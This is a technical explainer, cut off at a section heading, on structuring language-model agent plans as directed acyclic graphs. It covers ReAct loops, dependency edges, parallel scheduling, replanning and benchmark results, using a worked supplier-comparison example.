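# Planning language-model agent work as a dependency graph: construction, parallel execution and replanning

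## Background: agents, plans and directed acyclic graphs

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and other software carries them out, returning the results to the model before it chooses again. Some agents choose each action as they go. Others first write a plan, which can be a graph in which each node is a step and each arrow means that one step must finish before another can start. An ordinary program, with no language model in it, can use the graph to work out which steps can run at the same time and which steps a failure affects. The idea of writing a plan as a graph comes from AI planning in the 1970s, and since 2023 researchers have built it into many language-model systems. How much it helps depends on how good a graph the model can write before work begins, and on what the system does when the graph turns out to be wrong.

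### The act-and-observe loop

People use the word "agent" loosely. At a developer conference, Hannah Moran of Anthropic defined agents as "models using tools in a loop" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

A language model produces only text, so it cannot open a web page or query a database on its own. Software that does these things for the model is called a tool, and the developer tells the model what each tool does and what inputs it takes. To use a tool, the model outputs a tool call, which is a structured request containing the tool's name and arguments. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The developer's code (or Anthropic's servers, for a few tools) runs the operation and sends the result back to the model with the conversation so far. The model then either makes another tool call, which repeats the cycle, or writes its final answer.

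This cycle is usually called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) start from an agent that receives an observation oₜ at time t and takes an action aₜ. The agent chooses the action based on its context, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), which is everything it has done and seen up to that point. They then add another kind of action, the "thought", which is text that changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation. The thought is added to the context, so it can influence the next action.

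In the ReAct question-answering experiments, the model could search Wikipedia for an entity, look up a string on the page, or finish with an answer. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facs from two or more Wikipedia passages, the loop with thoughts answered 27.4% of questions correctly, against 25.7% for the same loop without them. Reasoning without tools did slightly better than either, at 29.4%. The model was Google's PaLM, which is much older and weaker than current models, so the comparison matters more than the scores. ReAct could take its facts from Wikipedia, and in a hand-checked sample of wrong answers, invented facts or reasoning caused none of its failures, against 56% of those of tool-free reasoning. However, ReAct sometimes got stuck repeating the same thoughts and actions. Developers still guard against endless repetition, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026)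 gives 10 to 25 iterations as a typical cap.

Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, surveyed 70 open-source agent projects and found the agent loop in 42 of them. The loop lets the model choose each action after seeing the latest result, so it never has to guess what a search will return. A model that writes a plan in advance gives up some of this advantage.

### What the loop costs

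Consider a small job. An agent has to compare two suppliers and write a memo about them, and the work falls into six steps.

| Step | Work | Minutes | Needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Fetch supplier 1's prices | 4 | nothing |
| B | Fetch supplier 2's prices | 6 | nothing |
| C | Fetch an exchange rate | 1 | nothing |
| D | Compare the prices | 2 | A, B and C |
| E | Check the delivery terms of the cheaper supplier | 5 | D |
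| F | Write the memo | 3 | D and E |

A loop that makes one call at a time spends 21 minutes on these steps, plus the time the model takes to decide what to do after each one. The first 11 minutes go to three independent fetches, which would take 6 minutes if they ran in parallel. Kim, Moon and colleagues (2023) give a similar example in *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling*. A ReAct agent asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality looks up Derrickson, reads the result, and only then looks up Wood.

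Working through one step at a time is slow on long jobs. In *Multi-Agent Computer Use*, Koh, Salakhutdinov and Fried (2026) ran a single agent that operated a computer through its screen on 200 long web-browsing tasks. The median task took 162 minutes. A single agent cannot save any of that time by working in parallel, although parallel work could not have saved all of it because much browsing is inherently sequential.

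Pausing the model after each step also increases the amount of text it has to read. The model services used in *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) keep no memory between calls, so a program has to resend the whole history each time the model resumes. If each step adds m tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and the job takes k steps, the model reads m × k(k − 1)/2 tokens of accumulated history, on top of k copies of the original instructions. The history comes to 15m tokens for six steps and 66m for twelve, so doubling the number of steps more than quadruples it.

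Xu and colleagues compared the loop with a system in which the model writes out all the steps before any tool runs. Averaged over six public benchmarks, their system used 64% fewer tokens, and its accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher. The biggest saving was on HotpotQA, where the average fell from 9,795 tokens per question to 1,986. Much of that saving came from not resending the prompt's six worked examples, which the loop sent at every step. On a set of school mathematics problems, where the prompt had one worked example, the average fell from 1,874 to 1,089.

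The loop's other weakness is that it keeps no explicit record of which steps depend on which. A transcript of the supplier job shows that the agent fetched the exchange rate third, but not whether the rate had to come third or what needed it. Wei's example is an agent that must "modify code, then run tests". The dependency exists only as text in the model's context, and if the model loses track of it, nothing else in the system will stop the tests from running first. Similarly, the agent in the supplier job could compare the prices and forget the exchange rate. If supplier 2's price list turned out to be last year's, the model would have to work out from the transcript that D, E and F need redoing but A and C do not.

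Wei describes the loop as a scheduler with a single ready unit. At any moment there is at most one next step, and the model's inference determines it, with no rule that anyone could inspect. Wei's design proposal includes no experiments. It makes a good case that the loop offers no guarantee about order, but it gives no reason to think that agents in loops often get the order wrong.

The complaint about speed applies less to newer models. According to Anthropic's *Parallel tool use*, Claude models from version 4 onwards issue several calls in one turn by default when a request benefits from it, so an agent today may well fetch A, B and C together. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026), which treats ReAct as the default agent architecture, counts such parallel calls as only a partial remedy for ReAct's slowness. The model also does not specify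 which calls depend on which, and the developer decides whether to run them together or in sequence. If a call fails because another had not yet finished, the developer's code returns an error and the model issues the call again on its next turn. This is a tolerable way to discover a dependency when reading files, but Anthropic suggests that running the calls in sequence may be better for tools that change something.

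### Directed acyclic graphs

A directed graph consists of a set of nodes V and a set of arrows E, each of which runs from one node to another. The standard word for an arrow is edge. In a plan, an edge from u to v, written u → v, means that v may start only after u has finished, and u is then a predecessor of v. A directed graph is acyclic if nobody who follows the arrows can ever get back to where they started. The supplier job has the nodes A to F and these edges:

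E = {A → D, B → D, C → D, D → E, D → F, E → F}

D has three predecessors and F has two. A, B and C have none.

A topological order is a list of all the nodes in which each one comes after its predecessors. Two examples are A, B, C, D, E, F and C, A, B, D, E, F. Six steps can be ordered in 720 ways, but only six of those are topological, because A, B and C can come first in any of their 3 × 2 × 1 arrangements, while D, E and F must follow in exactly that sequence. An agent in a loop that makes no mistakes will follow one of the six. The graph shows that the other five would have worked equally well, which the agent's transcript does not.

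The ready frontier, a term from Koh and colleagues, is the set of steps that could start now:

R = {v ∈ V : v has not started, and every predecessor of v has finished}

Wei defines a "ready set" in nearly the same way. When the supplier job starts, the frontier is {A, B, C}. Once all three steps have started, it is empty until the last of them finishes, and then it becomes {D}. After D finishes, it becomes {E}. F is not on the frontier yet because only one of its two predecessors has finished. A scheduler needs only this definition. It starts the steps on the frontier, waits for one to finish, and computes the frontier again. Wei gives the example of a bug fix that takes an agent in a loop eleven turns and would take six rounds if software started every ready step at once. This is an illustration, not a measurement, and it assumes that the planner has found all the parallel structure.

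Now suppose the planner adds the edge F → D so that the comparison can take account of something in the memo. A, B and C run as before. Then D waits for F, while F waits for D and E, and E waits for D. The frontier is empty with three steps left, and it stays empty because only a step that finishes can make another ready. Likewise, no step on any cycle can start, because each must wait for the one before it to finish.

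This kind of deadlock cannot occur without a cycle. If we trace back from any step that has not started to an unfinished predecessor, and repeat this from each step we reach, we must eventually stop, because the graph is finite and has no cycles. The step where we stop has no unfinished predecessors, so it is either ready or already running.

Software can therefore look for cycles before any work begins. A method Arthur Kahn published in 1962 repeatedly removes a node that has no predecessors, along with its outgoing edges. If nodes remain but all of them have predecessors, the graph contains a cycle. Otherwise, the order of removal is a topological order. The running time grows in proportion to the number of nodes and edges, so it is negligible for a plan of a few dozen steps. But the method detects only cycles. If the planner had forgotten the edge C → D, the graph would pass, and the scheduler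 would start the comparison without the exchange rate if the rate arrived late.

An acyclic graph can still represent repetitive work, such as testing, fixing and testing again. A plan can list the repeated steps as separate nodes (first test → fix → second test) or keep the whole cycle inside one node. Koh and colleagues' system assigns every node to an agent that runs its own ReAct loop, so the graph organizes a set of loops.

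### From NOAH to language models

People usually think of a plan as a list. Sacerdoti (1975), in *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans*, attributed this to the way people usually carry out plans, one step at a time, but saw no reason for the plan itself to be linear. He proposed the procedural net, which represents a plan as a partial ordering of actions: some pairs have a fixed order and others have none. The planner fixes an order only where it must, a policy that later writers called least commitment. Sacerdoti wanted to handle problems that a planner can make much harder by committing too early to one order for its subgoals, rather than to gain speed. He argued that the procedural net let a program deal with such problems directly.

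*A Structure For Plans and Behavior* (Sacerdoti, 1975) describes NOAH (Nets of Action Hierarchies), the programs that used the net. NOAH was part of a system for guiding an apprentice mechanic through jobs such as assembling an air compressor. Project managers already drew networks of this kind to schedule large projects, and planning researchers soon noticed the connection.

NOAH relied on expertise about actions that its builders had stored in it. The language-model systems of 2023 did not need this, because the model reads a request in plain language and writes the steps and their dependencies itself. Other software then carries out the steps. In *HuggingGPT* (Shen, Song and colleagues, 2023), ChatGPT turns a request into a list of tasks for specialised AI models, and each task has a "dep" field listing the tasks it depends on. In one example, the first task detects the pose of a figure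 in a picture, and the second uses that pose to generate a new image of a girl reading a book. The first task has no prerequisite, and the second lists the first as a dependency. Tasks with no outstanding dependencies run in parallel.

Xu and colleagues' ReWOO followed two months later. It splits the work between a Planner that writes all the steps, a Worker that calls the tools, and a Solver that composes the answer. Because the Planner writes the steps before any tool runs, it gives each result a label, and later steps use that label in place of the result. Each use of a label is in effect an edge in a dependency graph. By December 2023, Kim and colleagues had developed LLMCompiler, in which a model writes an explicit directed acyclic graph of tool calls and a separate component starts each call when its inputs are available.

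Since then, graphs have been used in so many parts of language-model systems that the word "graph" alone explains little. *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes graphs that help a model reason about a plan from graphs that govern its execution. In one system it discusses, a model uses a graph to calculate the shortest time in which a set of tasks could finish, without running any of them. A wrong edge in that graph gives a wrong number. In a graph that governs execution, a missing edge can cause a step to start before its inputs exist, and an unnecessary edge can delay work that was ready to start.

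## What the nodes and edges of a plan graph mean

We can't tell whether an edge is missing or unnecessary unless we know what it stands for, and the letters and arrows of the supplier job don't show that. They also omit most of what software needs to run the plan, such as who does each step and how one step's result gets into the next.

### What a node records

A planner usually writes each node as a short record in JSON, a text format that programs can read. Five minutes into the supplier job, the plan might look like this:

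```json
[
  {"id": "A", "goal": "Fetch supplier 1's prices", "worker": "price_lookup",
   "inputs": {"supplier": 1}, "needs": [], "status": "finished"},
  {"id": "B", "goal": "Fetch supplier 2's prices", "worker": "price_lookup",
   "inputs": {"supplier": 2}, "needs": [], "status": "running"},
  {"id": "C", "goal": "Fetch the exchange rate", "worker": "rate_lookup",
   "inputs": {"pair": "EUR/USD"}, "needs": [], "status": "finished"},
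  {"id": "D", "goal": "Compare the prices", "worker": "model",
   "inputs": {"first": "$A.prices", "second": "$B.prices", "rate": "$C.rate"},
   "needs": ["A", "B", "C"], "status": "waiting"},
  {"id": "E", "goal": "Check delivery terms", "worker": "terms_lookup",
   "inputs": {"supplier": "$D.cheaper"}, "needs": ["D"], "status": "waiting"},
  {"id": "F", "goal": "Write the memo", "worker": "model",
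   "inputs": {"comparison": "$D.table", "terms": "$E.terms"},
   "needs": ["D", "E"], "status": "waiting"}
]
```

The `goal` field describes the step, and `worker` names the tool or agent that carries it out (here "model" means another call to a language model). `inputs` holds what the worker receives, and `needs` lists the node's predecessors. The planner writes these fields before the run, and the scheduler updates `status` during it.

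The inputs that begin with a dollar sign are placeholders, like ReWOO's labels. The scheduler replaces `$A.prices` with the real prices once A has finished. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) uses a similar notation, in which `$1.events[0].id` stands for the ID of the first event that call 1 returned. Its placeholders can select part of an earlier result but cannot calculate anything with it. A call can refer only to calls written before it, so the model cannot write a cycle.

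In the supplier plan, every predecessor listed in `needs` also appears in a placeholder, so a program can compare the two fields to find missing dependencies. If the planner forgot to list C among D's predecessors, the program would find `$C.rate` with no matching entry in `needs`. A cycle check cannot detect this omission.

When each worker is a whole agent, as in Koh and colleagues' system, most of the record is prose. The worker sees only its own instruction, so the planner has to include every name, date and price the worker needs in it. The record also lists files to load onto the worker's machine. The planner must leave this list empty at the start because the files do not exist yet. If it guessed a name, the name would almost certainly match nothing, and the software would start the worker without the file.

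Other systems record more about whether a step worked. *GraSP* (Xia, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives each node a list of conditions that must hold before it starts, the effects it should have, and a check on the result. *DAGent* (Liu, Sun and Tan, 2026) describes a research system that adds nodes in batches as results come in. Its planner marks each finished node as Success, Uncertain or Not Found. A search can finish without finding anything, and a scheduler that checked only for completion would still go straight on to the next step.

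### Three reasons for an edge

Every edge in the supplier job is a data dependency, meaning that one step needs another's output. Data dependencies are the easiest kind to spot because the plan contains a placeholder for that output.

A state dependency is harder to see. It exists when one step changes something that another step relies on, even if no output passes between them. Wei's example of modifying code and then running tests is one. The editing tool returns only a confirmation that it saved the file, and the test command needs only a folder name, so no placeholder connects the two steps. A scheduler that took its edges from placeholders alone would put both steps on the ready frontier at once, and might well test the old code. Nothing would crash, and the agent would receive a normal-looking report on code that had since been replaced. *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026)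 therefore defines an edge between two calls to mean that the later one needs either an output or a state change that the earlier one produced.

Two steps may also need something they cannot share, such as an account that allows one login at a time. Either step could go first, as long as they do not run at the same time. In a plan made only of nodes and arrows, the only way to keep them from overlapping is to draw an arrow between them, which fixes an order where none is needed.

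Labeling each edge with the reason for it is useful. Xia and colleagues use the labels data, state and order, where an order edge comes from past experience or from a conflict over a resource. Their software treats order edges as soft and the other two kinds as hard, meaning it removes them only with proof that they are obsolete. If the model proposes a graph with a cycle, the software breaks the cycle by dropping low-confidence soft edges, which it could not choose safely without the labels.

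Software can find some of these conflicts for itself if each tool declares what it reads and writes, as Kovalenko and Redchych's tools do. They borrow a rule from compilers. Let R(u) and W(u) be the sets of things that call u reads and writes. Two calls u and v conflict if

W(u) ∩ (R(v) ∪ W(v)) ≠ ∅ or W(v) ∩ R(u) ≠ ∅

Two steps conflict when at least one of them writes something that the other reads or writes. Two price lookups never conflict, because neither writes anything. Editing and testing do, because the edit writes files that the tests read. The rule is symmetric, so it can establish that the order of editing and testing matters, but not which should come first. Testing first would make sense if the aim were to find out whether the bug existed. The direction of the edge depends on the purpose of the plan, so the planner has to supply it.

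Placeholders make this analysis more cautious. A tool that moves a calendar event declares that it writes to that event. If the event's ID is still a placeholder when the software analyses the plan, it has to assume that the call could affect any event in the calendar.

Most tools come with much poorer declarations than these. Trofimov and Novikov (2026), in *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail*, note that shared tool interfaces usually do not show whether a call had an effect or can safely be reordered with another. They examined 98,291 tools from the official registry of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. According to Kovalenko and Redchych's summary, annotations were widespread but too coarse to show what a call does. Command lines provide even less information. *CoAgent* (2026) observes that bash, which many agents use for almost everything,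 keeps no record of what a command reads or writes. It proposes a separate agent that is allowed to read the system but not change it, and that builds tools with their reads and writes marked.

A planner without declarations can use a rough rule. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents* (2026) describes parallel reads as relatively safe and warns that parallel writes can leave a system in an inconsistent state. The rule for reads holds only while nothing else is writing. For example, running tests is mostly reading, but it goes wrong if an edit is under way.

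Many plausible orderings are not strictly necessary. Yue and colleagues had language models judge the relationships among 50,011 tools, with three models voting and a fourth breaking ties. This produced 147,503 edges, of which the models judged only 43,087 (29%) to be hard dependencies. The share in an actual plan could be quite different, because the models judged tools in general, and particular calls to two related tools may have nothing to do with each other. Still, a planner that added an edge wherever two tools seemed related would probably delay a lot of work unnecessarily.

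A plan graph is a set of claims about a job, and the job does not change when the claims are wrong. Liu, Chen and colleagues write in their survey that deleting an edge from the controller does not remove the actual prerequisite. They also infer that a missing state dependency can misdirect a repair. Suppose the agent revises its edit after the tests have run. The software follows the edges forward from the edit to find what else needs redoing. If no edge runs from the edit to the tests, the old test result stays marked as finished.

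### Lists, trees and workflows with loops

A list is also a graph, with one edge from each step to the next. Writing the supplier job as A → B → C → D → E → F keeps every required ordering but also makes B wait for A, and C for B, unnecessarily. Like the loop's transcript, the list doesn't show that B and C are unaffected if supplier 1's prices change. Xia and colleagues treat a list as the special case of their graph in which every edge is an order edge.

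In a tree, each node has at most one parent. Planners often use trees to divide a goal into subgoals, and an edge then means "is part of" rather than "comes after". A tree cannot record the order of the supplier job because D has three predecessors. When a tree's edges show order, its branches cannot merge, but jobs that gather information usually end by combining it. In one of Koh and colleagues' tasks, five workers looked up five Hong Kong restaurants, and another worker put the results into one spreadsheet.

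A general workflow can contain branches and loops. AFlow, a system in Liu, Chen and colleagues' survey, searches for workflows of this kind before deployment. A model that writes its plan as Python code can also express any graph, along with loops and arithmetic. Kovalenko and Redchych chose a less expressive form so that software can work out which calls are unnecessary and which can be reordered. Unrestricted loops make this kind of analysis difficult, because no method can determine for every possible program whether it will finish. An acyclic plan with n nodes ends after n steps if each step finishes.

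### Repetition and choice without cycles

Because the graph is this simple, it can't directly express loops such as "repeat until the tests pass" or conditions such as "if the font is missing, install it." A whole loop can be kept inside one node, but then the scheduler has no access to the individual rounds.

Unrolling the loop into separate nodes, such as test 1 → fix 1 → test 2 → fix 2 → test 3, forces the planner to choose the number of rounds before it knows how many the bug will need. If test 3 fails, the plan has no fix node left to run. If test 1 passes, the other four nodes are unnecessary, and the scheduler needs some way to skip them.

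When pre-written branches lead to the same node, the scheduler must count a skipped node as finished. Suppose a plan has one node for the case where the font is installed and another for the case where it is missing, and both lead to a node that saves the document. Only one of the two will run, so the save would never start if it had to wait for both to run. Koh and colleagues face a similar problem when their planner cancels a running node. Their software runs the dependent nodes anyway, with a cancellation notice in place of the missing result. The planner should then also remove the cancelled node from the final step's predecessors, so that the notice is not included in the material for the answer.

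A choice between different steps needs a branch, but a placeholder can handle a choice between values. The supplier plan does not fix in advance whose delivery terms to check, yet it needs only one node for the check because the placeholder `$D.cheaper` will hold whichever supplier is chosen.

The third option is to leave the choice out of the plan and revise the plan later. In another of Koh and colleagues' tasks, the first plan sent one worker to change a document's font to Times New Roman, but the worker found that the font was not installed. The planner then added a node to install the font, reopen the document and apply the font again. To include this as a branch in the first plan, the planner would have had to anticipate the missing font and everything else that might go wrong with a word processor.

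Repetition works the same way. A node that has run stays in the graph, and the planner adds a new node to try again. The final graph for one task, counting the extra-legroom seats on a Ryanair flight from Birmingham to Porto, contains a first attempt, three retries in a row and two abandoned alternatives. The retries form an unrolled loop whose length the planner did not have to set in advance. Liu, Sun and Tan also turn retries into new nodes, but allow at most three attempts at any one subtask. Their new nodes can depend only on nodes that have already run, so adding them cannot create a cycle.

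Revising the plan later requires calling the planner again. It also weakens the checks that software can make before the run, since those checks cover only the part of the plan that exists then.

### What passes along an edge

An edge makes a node wait for its predecessor, and it can also determine what information the next worker receives. A tool usually receives a value that fills a placeholder. An agent can receive much more, and the simplest choice would be to pass it the predecessor's full history, including every search and every page read. This loses nothing, but the text soon accumulates. A summary is far shorter but may omit a detail that a later step needs.

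Liu, Sun and Tan combine the two. Each worker ends by writing a summary that contains its answer, a brief explanation, the main steps it took, its confidence from 0 to 1 and any remaining uncertainties. The software also keeps the worker's full history. A new worker receives only the summaries of its direct predecessors, a policy they call selective propagation. The amount it has to read therefore depends on the number of those predecessors, not on the size of the graph. If a summary is not enough, the worker can name a predecessor and describe what it needs. A language model then searches that predecessor's history and returns the relevant passages with their sources.

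Under this policy, an edge can matter even if it doesn't affect timing. F must wait for E, which must wait for D, so the edge D → F does not change when the memo can start. But without that edge, the worker writing the memo would receive the delivery terms but not the price comparison.

Liu, Sun and Tan removed these parts one at a time, using Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The BrowseComp-Plus benchmark has 150 questions to answer from a fixed collection of documents. The other two benchmarks, 103 text-only questions from GAIA and 100 Chinese-language questions from xbench-DeepSearch, require web searches. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the change from the full system in brackets.

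| Version | BrowseComp-Plus | GAIA | xbench-DeepSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 47.3 | 55.3 | 65.0 |
| Without selective propagation | 34.7 (−12.6) | 44.7 (−10.6) | 57.0 (−8.0) |
| Without summaries | 39.3 (−8.0) | 47.6 (−7.7) | 60.0 (−5.0) |
| Without full histories | 43.3 (−4.0) | 52.4 (−2.9) | 63.0 (−2.0) |

Removing selective propagation reduced performance the most on all three benchmarks. Taken at face value, this suggests that choosing which predecessors' findings a worker receives matters even more than condensing those findings. It would also mean that an unnecessary edge can lower accuracy as well as delay work, because it gives the worker irrelevant text. Liu, Sun and Tan argue that every extra edge lowers accuracy for this reason, but they did not test the claim by adding edges.

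These numbers are uncertain because each comes from a single run, and the drop from removing full histories amounts to only six questions on BrowseComp-Plus, three on GAIA and two on xbench-DeepSearch. More importantly, the paper does not specify what the workers received instead when selective propagation or the summaries were missing. If the system tried to pass on everything, much of it may not have fit within the 8,192-token cap on each worker's prompt, and a model with room for more text might have lost less.

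Removing full histories had little effect, probably because workers rarely consulted them. They did so in 22.0% of BrowseComp-Plus tasks, 13.6% of GAIA tasks and 11.0% of xbench-DeepSearch tasks. Liu, Sun and Tan estimate that consulting the histories changed the outcome in about one in five of those tasks. A summary was therefore usually enough for these questions, which all have short answers that a judge can check. A job that depends on exact wording, such as comparing two contracts, might need the histories more often.

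### Inheriting a machine

Some of what a step leaves behind cannot be put into words. For example, an agent that operates a computer through its screen may have logged in to a website, half filled in a form and opened six tabs. Koh and colleagues stress that a worker can see only part of the machine's state at any moment, and that once it stops, a later worker often cannot observe the relevant part again.

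Their solution is to give the new worker a copy of its predecessor's computer. Each worker has its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that software can save and copy. If the planner writes `init_from` and a predecessor's name in a node's record, the new worker starts from the predecessor's final state, including its open applications, browser tabs, typed text and downloaded files. The new worker's instruction should describe only the remaining work. The `variant_of` field instead copies the machine as it was before the named worker began, which is useful for a fresh attempt with a different method.

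One task asked for a list of short-haired dogs that were good with children and cats and had been listed for at least 30 days on Petfinder, a pet adoption site. The first worker ran out of time before setting all the filters. After several more attempts, a worker started from a results page with every filter already set. It was told to read off the dogs without changing the filters or navigating elsewhere, and it produced the final list.

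Koh and colleagues did not report results with inheritance switched off, so we do not know how much of their system's success is due to it. A node can have many predecessors but can inherit only one machine, because nobody can merge two running desktops. Findings from the other predecessors have to arrive as text or files. Inheritance also preserves mistakes, so the planner's instructions advise a fresh start if the earlier worker's browser crashed or ended up on the wrong site.

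Copying a machine also does not copy anything outside it. A website may have ended a session that the copied browser still shows as open. Kovalenko and Redchych class sending an email as a destructive action. All it does to the mailbox is add a message, but nobody can make the recipients unread it. If a worker sends an email and the planner then starts a variant from the machine's earlier state, the new worker will find no record of the message and may send it again.

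## How planners work out which steps depend on which

A planner can add an edge that the job does not need, or leave out one that it does. Both mistakes are harder to avoid in practice than in the supplier job, which comes already divided into six steps. A real planner starts from a short request and has to find the steps as well as the edges, usually before any tool has run.

### A false edge and a missing edge

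With the correct graph, the supplier job takes 16 minutes if every step starts as soon as it is ready. The three fetches take 6 minutes because B is the slowest, and then D, E and F take 2, 5 and 3. If the planner adds A → B, perhaps only because it listed supplier 1 first, B has to wait 4 minutes for prices it never uses, and everything after it is 4 minutes late.

| Plan | Delivery check starts | Memo finished | Memo |
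|---|---|---|---|
| Correct graph | minute 8 | minute 16 | right |
| False edge A → B | minute 12 | minute 20 | right |
| Missing edge D → E | minute 0 | minute 11 | may describe the wrong supplier |
| Two delivery checks, neither needing D | minute 0 | minute 11 | right |

A missing edge can do more harm. Without D → E, the delivery check can run at the start, before D has identified the cheaper supplier. If the plan still contains the placeholder `$D.cheaper`, the scheduler has no value to substitute and the step fails, which at least exposes the mistake. But if the planner wrote `"supplier": 1` instead, the check succeeds, D finds that supplier 2 is cheaper, and the memo recommends supplier 2 based on supplier 1's delivery terms. This run is also faster than the correct one, so judging plans by speed would favor it.

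The planner can leave out D → E if it changes the steps to match. It could schedule checks of both suppliers' terms from the start and include only the relevant set in the memo. This adds five minutes of work, but the plan still finishes at minute 11.

Adding too many uncertain edges would turn the graph back into a list, with steps run one at a time. A planner might still add them to be safe, since a false edge usually only causes delay. Where workers receive their predecessors' summaries, as in DAGent, each extra edge also gives a worker more to read.

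### Asking the model for prerequisites

The simplest way to get the dependencies is to ask the model for them. *SPIN* (Ozaki and Patel, 2026) describes a planner for industrial maintenance that writes four lines for each step: the task, the agent that will do it, the steps it depends on, and the expected output. The dependency line contains either "None" or the numbers of earlier steps.

In one example, an agent must decide whether to recommend a new work order for Chiller 9, a cooling machine. Step 1 of the plan retrieves the work orders for May and June, step 2 checks for anomalies and alerts in the same months, step 3 weighs the two results, and step 4 creates a work order if step 3 recommends one. The plan lists step 1 as a prerequisite of step 2, but nothing in step 2's description uses the work orders, so this looks like a false edge. Without it, steps 1 and 2 could run at the same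 time, but the plan as written runs all four steps in sequence.

A model may link two steps because it wrote one straight after the other, which is a poor reason to assume that one depends on the other. *TraceCompiler* (2026) describes a system that recovers dependencies from records of finished agent conversations. On 3,350 of these records, only 58% of the links were correct when a simple rule linked neighboring steps, and 23% were correct when every pair of steps was linked.

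Qiao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Agentic Workflow Generation*, expect models to find it hard to write a graph directly, so they split the request into two parts. The model first lists the steps in an order that would work. It then writes the edges between them, which it can write compactly as pairs of step numbers.

Another precaution is to ask the model more than once. In *Graph-enhanced Large Language Models in Asynchronous Plan Reasoning*, Lin, La Malfa and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 work out the dependencies in how-to articles several times, and kept an article only if at least four answers agreed. This removes answers that vary between attempts, but not mistakes the model makes every time.

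### What the tests of 2024 measured

Lin and colleagues combined these articles with an older collection to make AsyncHow, a benchmark of about 1,600 everyday tasks. Each question lists the steps, their durations and the order constraints, and the answer is the shortest possible time to finish the task. For the supplier job, that would be 16 minutes.

GPT-4 answered 13.0% of the questions correctly with no examples, and 65.7% with three worked examples that spelled out the reasoning. It reached 77.7% with one version of Lin and colleagues' Plan Like a Graph method, which told it to build a graph before answering. Accuracy fell as the tasks grew, and even with this method GPT-4 struggled when the total number of nodes and edges reached 18. The supplier job has 17 by their count, which includes a start and an end node and leaves out redundant edges such as D → F. In some wrong answers, GPT-4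 made a step wait for others that could have run at the same time, in effect adding a false edge.

These questions supply the dependencies, so they test whether a model can use a graph rather than whether it can find one. Lin and colleagues also measured the second ability, by comparing GPT-4's edges with reference edges written by people. Precision is the share of the model's edges that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference edges that the model found. A single score combines them:

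F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Even an early model like GPT-4 could order everyday tasks about as well as people. It scored 0.90 on one set of tasks and 0.86 on another, while human annotators scored 0.89 on both.

F1 is almost the same for the two kinds of mistake. Adding A → B to the supplier plan makes it finish four minutes late and gives precision 6/7, recall 1 and F1 0.92. Dropping D → E means the plan may describe the wrong supplier, and gives precision 1, recall 5/6 and F1 0.91.

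Qiao and colleagues' benchmark, WorFBench, is harder because the model also has to find the steps. Its 2,146 test tasks include tool calls, reasoning problems and simulated household jobs. GPT-4 scored 67.3 out of 100 for the sequence of steps but only 52.5 for the graph. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did no better on graphs, at 52.5 and 51.6. Graph scores improved when models received the correct list of steps and had to produce only the edges, but the researchers still judged the results unsatisfactory.

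The scoring method magnifies small errors, so the 15-point gap does not necessarily indicate a serious weakness in drawing edges. The graph score depends on the largest set of steps whose edges all match the reference, so one wrong edge removes a whole step from the match. If we add A → B to the supplier plan, the list A, B, C, D, E, F still gets full marks as a sequence, but the graph match must leave out either A or B. Five of the six steps then match, for a score of 83. (This ignores the start and end markers that the benchmark adds.) Omitting D → E also gives 83. GPT-4's gap is therefore about the size of the drop that one wrong edge would cause in a six-step plan.

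Qiao and colleagues examined GPT-4's worst graphs and attributed most of the errors to a lack of knowledge about the environment. They also fine-tuned two small models on dependency graphs, which improved results a lot on familiar kinds of task and less on others. Instead of fine-tuning, a developer can give an existing model more information about its tools.

### Matching outputs to inputs

A tool that sends a payment reminder may need a contact ID that the user never mentioned, so another tool must look it up first. In *HyperAgent*, Zhai, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to identify such dependencies systematically by recording which tools' outputs can serve as inputs to which other tools.

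They start from a dataset in which experts have already checked such matches. They represent each tool as a hyperedge, an edge that can join more than two nodes, running from all of the tool's required inputs to all of its outputs, because a tool cannot run until it has every required input. Inputs and outputs alone would miss state dependencies, such as having to log in before reading a private mailbox, so GPT-4o proposed further links between what tools change and what they require. Human annotators checked these links.

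The model first lists the operations a request seems to call for and any values the request contains. Software finds tools with descriptions similar to those operations, then searches backward for tools that could supply their inputs, repeating the search for up to a set number of rounds. The planner receives the resulting small map of tools and writes a graph of subtasks, identifying the output and input that justify each edge.

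HyperAgent chooses the exact tools for a subtask only when it is ready to run. Software then lists the inputs still missing and searches for tools that could provide them. Waiting helps because an earlier step may have already produced a needed value, making a planned lookup unnecessary.

In the supplier job, this kind of matching would not support the false edge A → B, because a price lookup needs a supplier's ID and supplier 1's price list does not provide supplier 2's ID. The matching would be less reliable for D → E. The delivery check also needs a supplier's ID, but the request already contains two, so nothing in the tool's description indicates that the check must wait for the comparison. Only the purpose of the request makes D necessary, and the planner still has to work that out.

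Zhai and colleagues tested HyperAgent on AppWorld, which simulates email, payment, shopping and other apps. With GPT-4o, a ReAct agent completed 48.8% of the normal test tasks and 30.2% of a harder set. HyperAgent's scores with the same model are 63.1% and 35.7% in one of the paper's tables, but 67.1% and 40.2% in another. A simpler plan-then-execute agent scores 44.6% on the normal tasks in the first table and 63.1% in the second, the same figure listed for HyperAgent in the first. HyperAgent beats ReAct on either set of figures, but its advantage over other planners is uncertain.

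In one ablation, Zhai and colleagues removed the map of tools from the planner's prompt. In another, they kept the map but replaced the search for missing inputs with choosing the tools whose descriptions best matched the subtask. Each change lowered the completion rate on both test sets. They did not count wrong edges, so part of the benefit may come from finding the right tools rather than ordering them correctly.

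### Matching effects to preconditions

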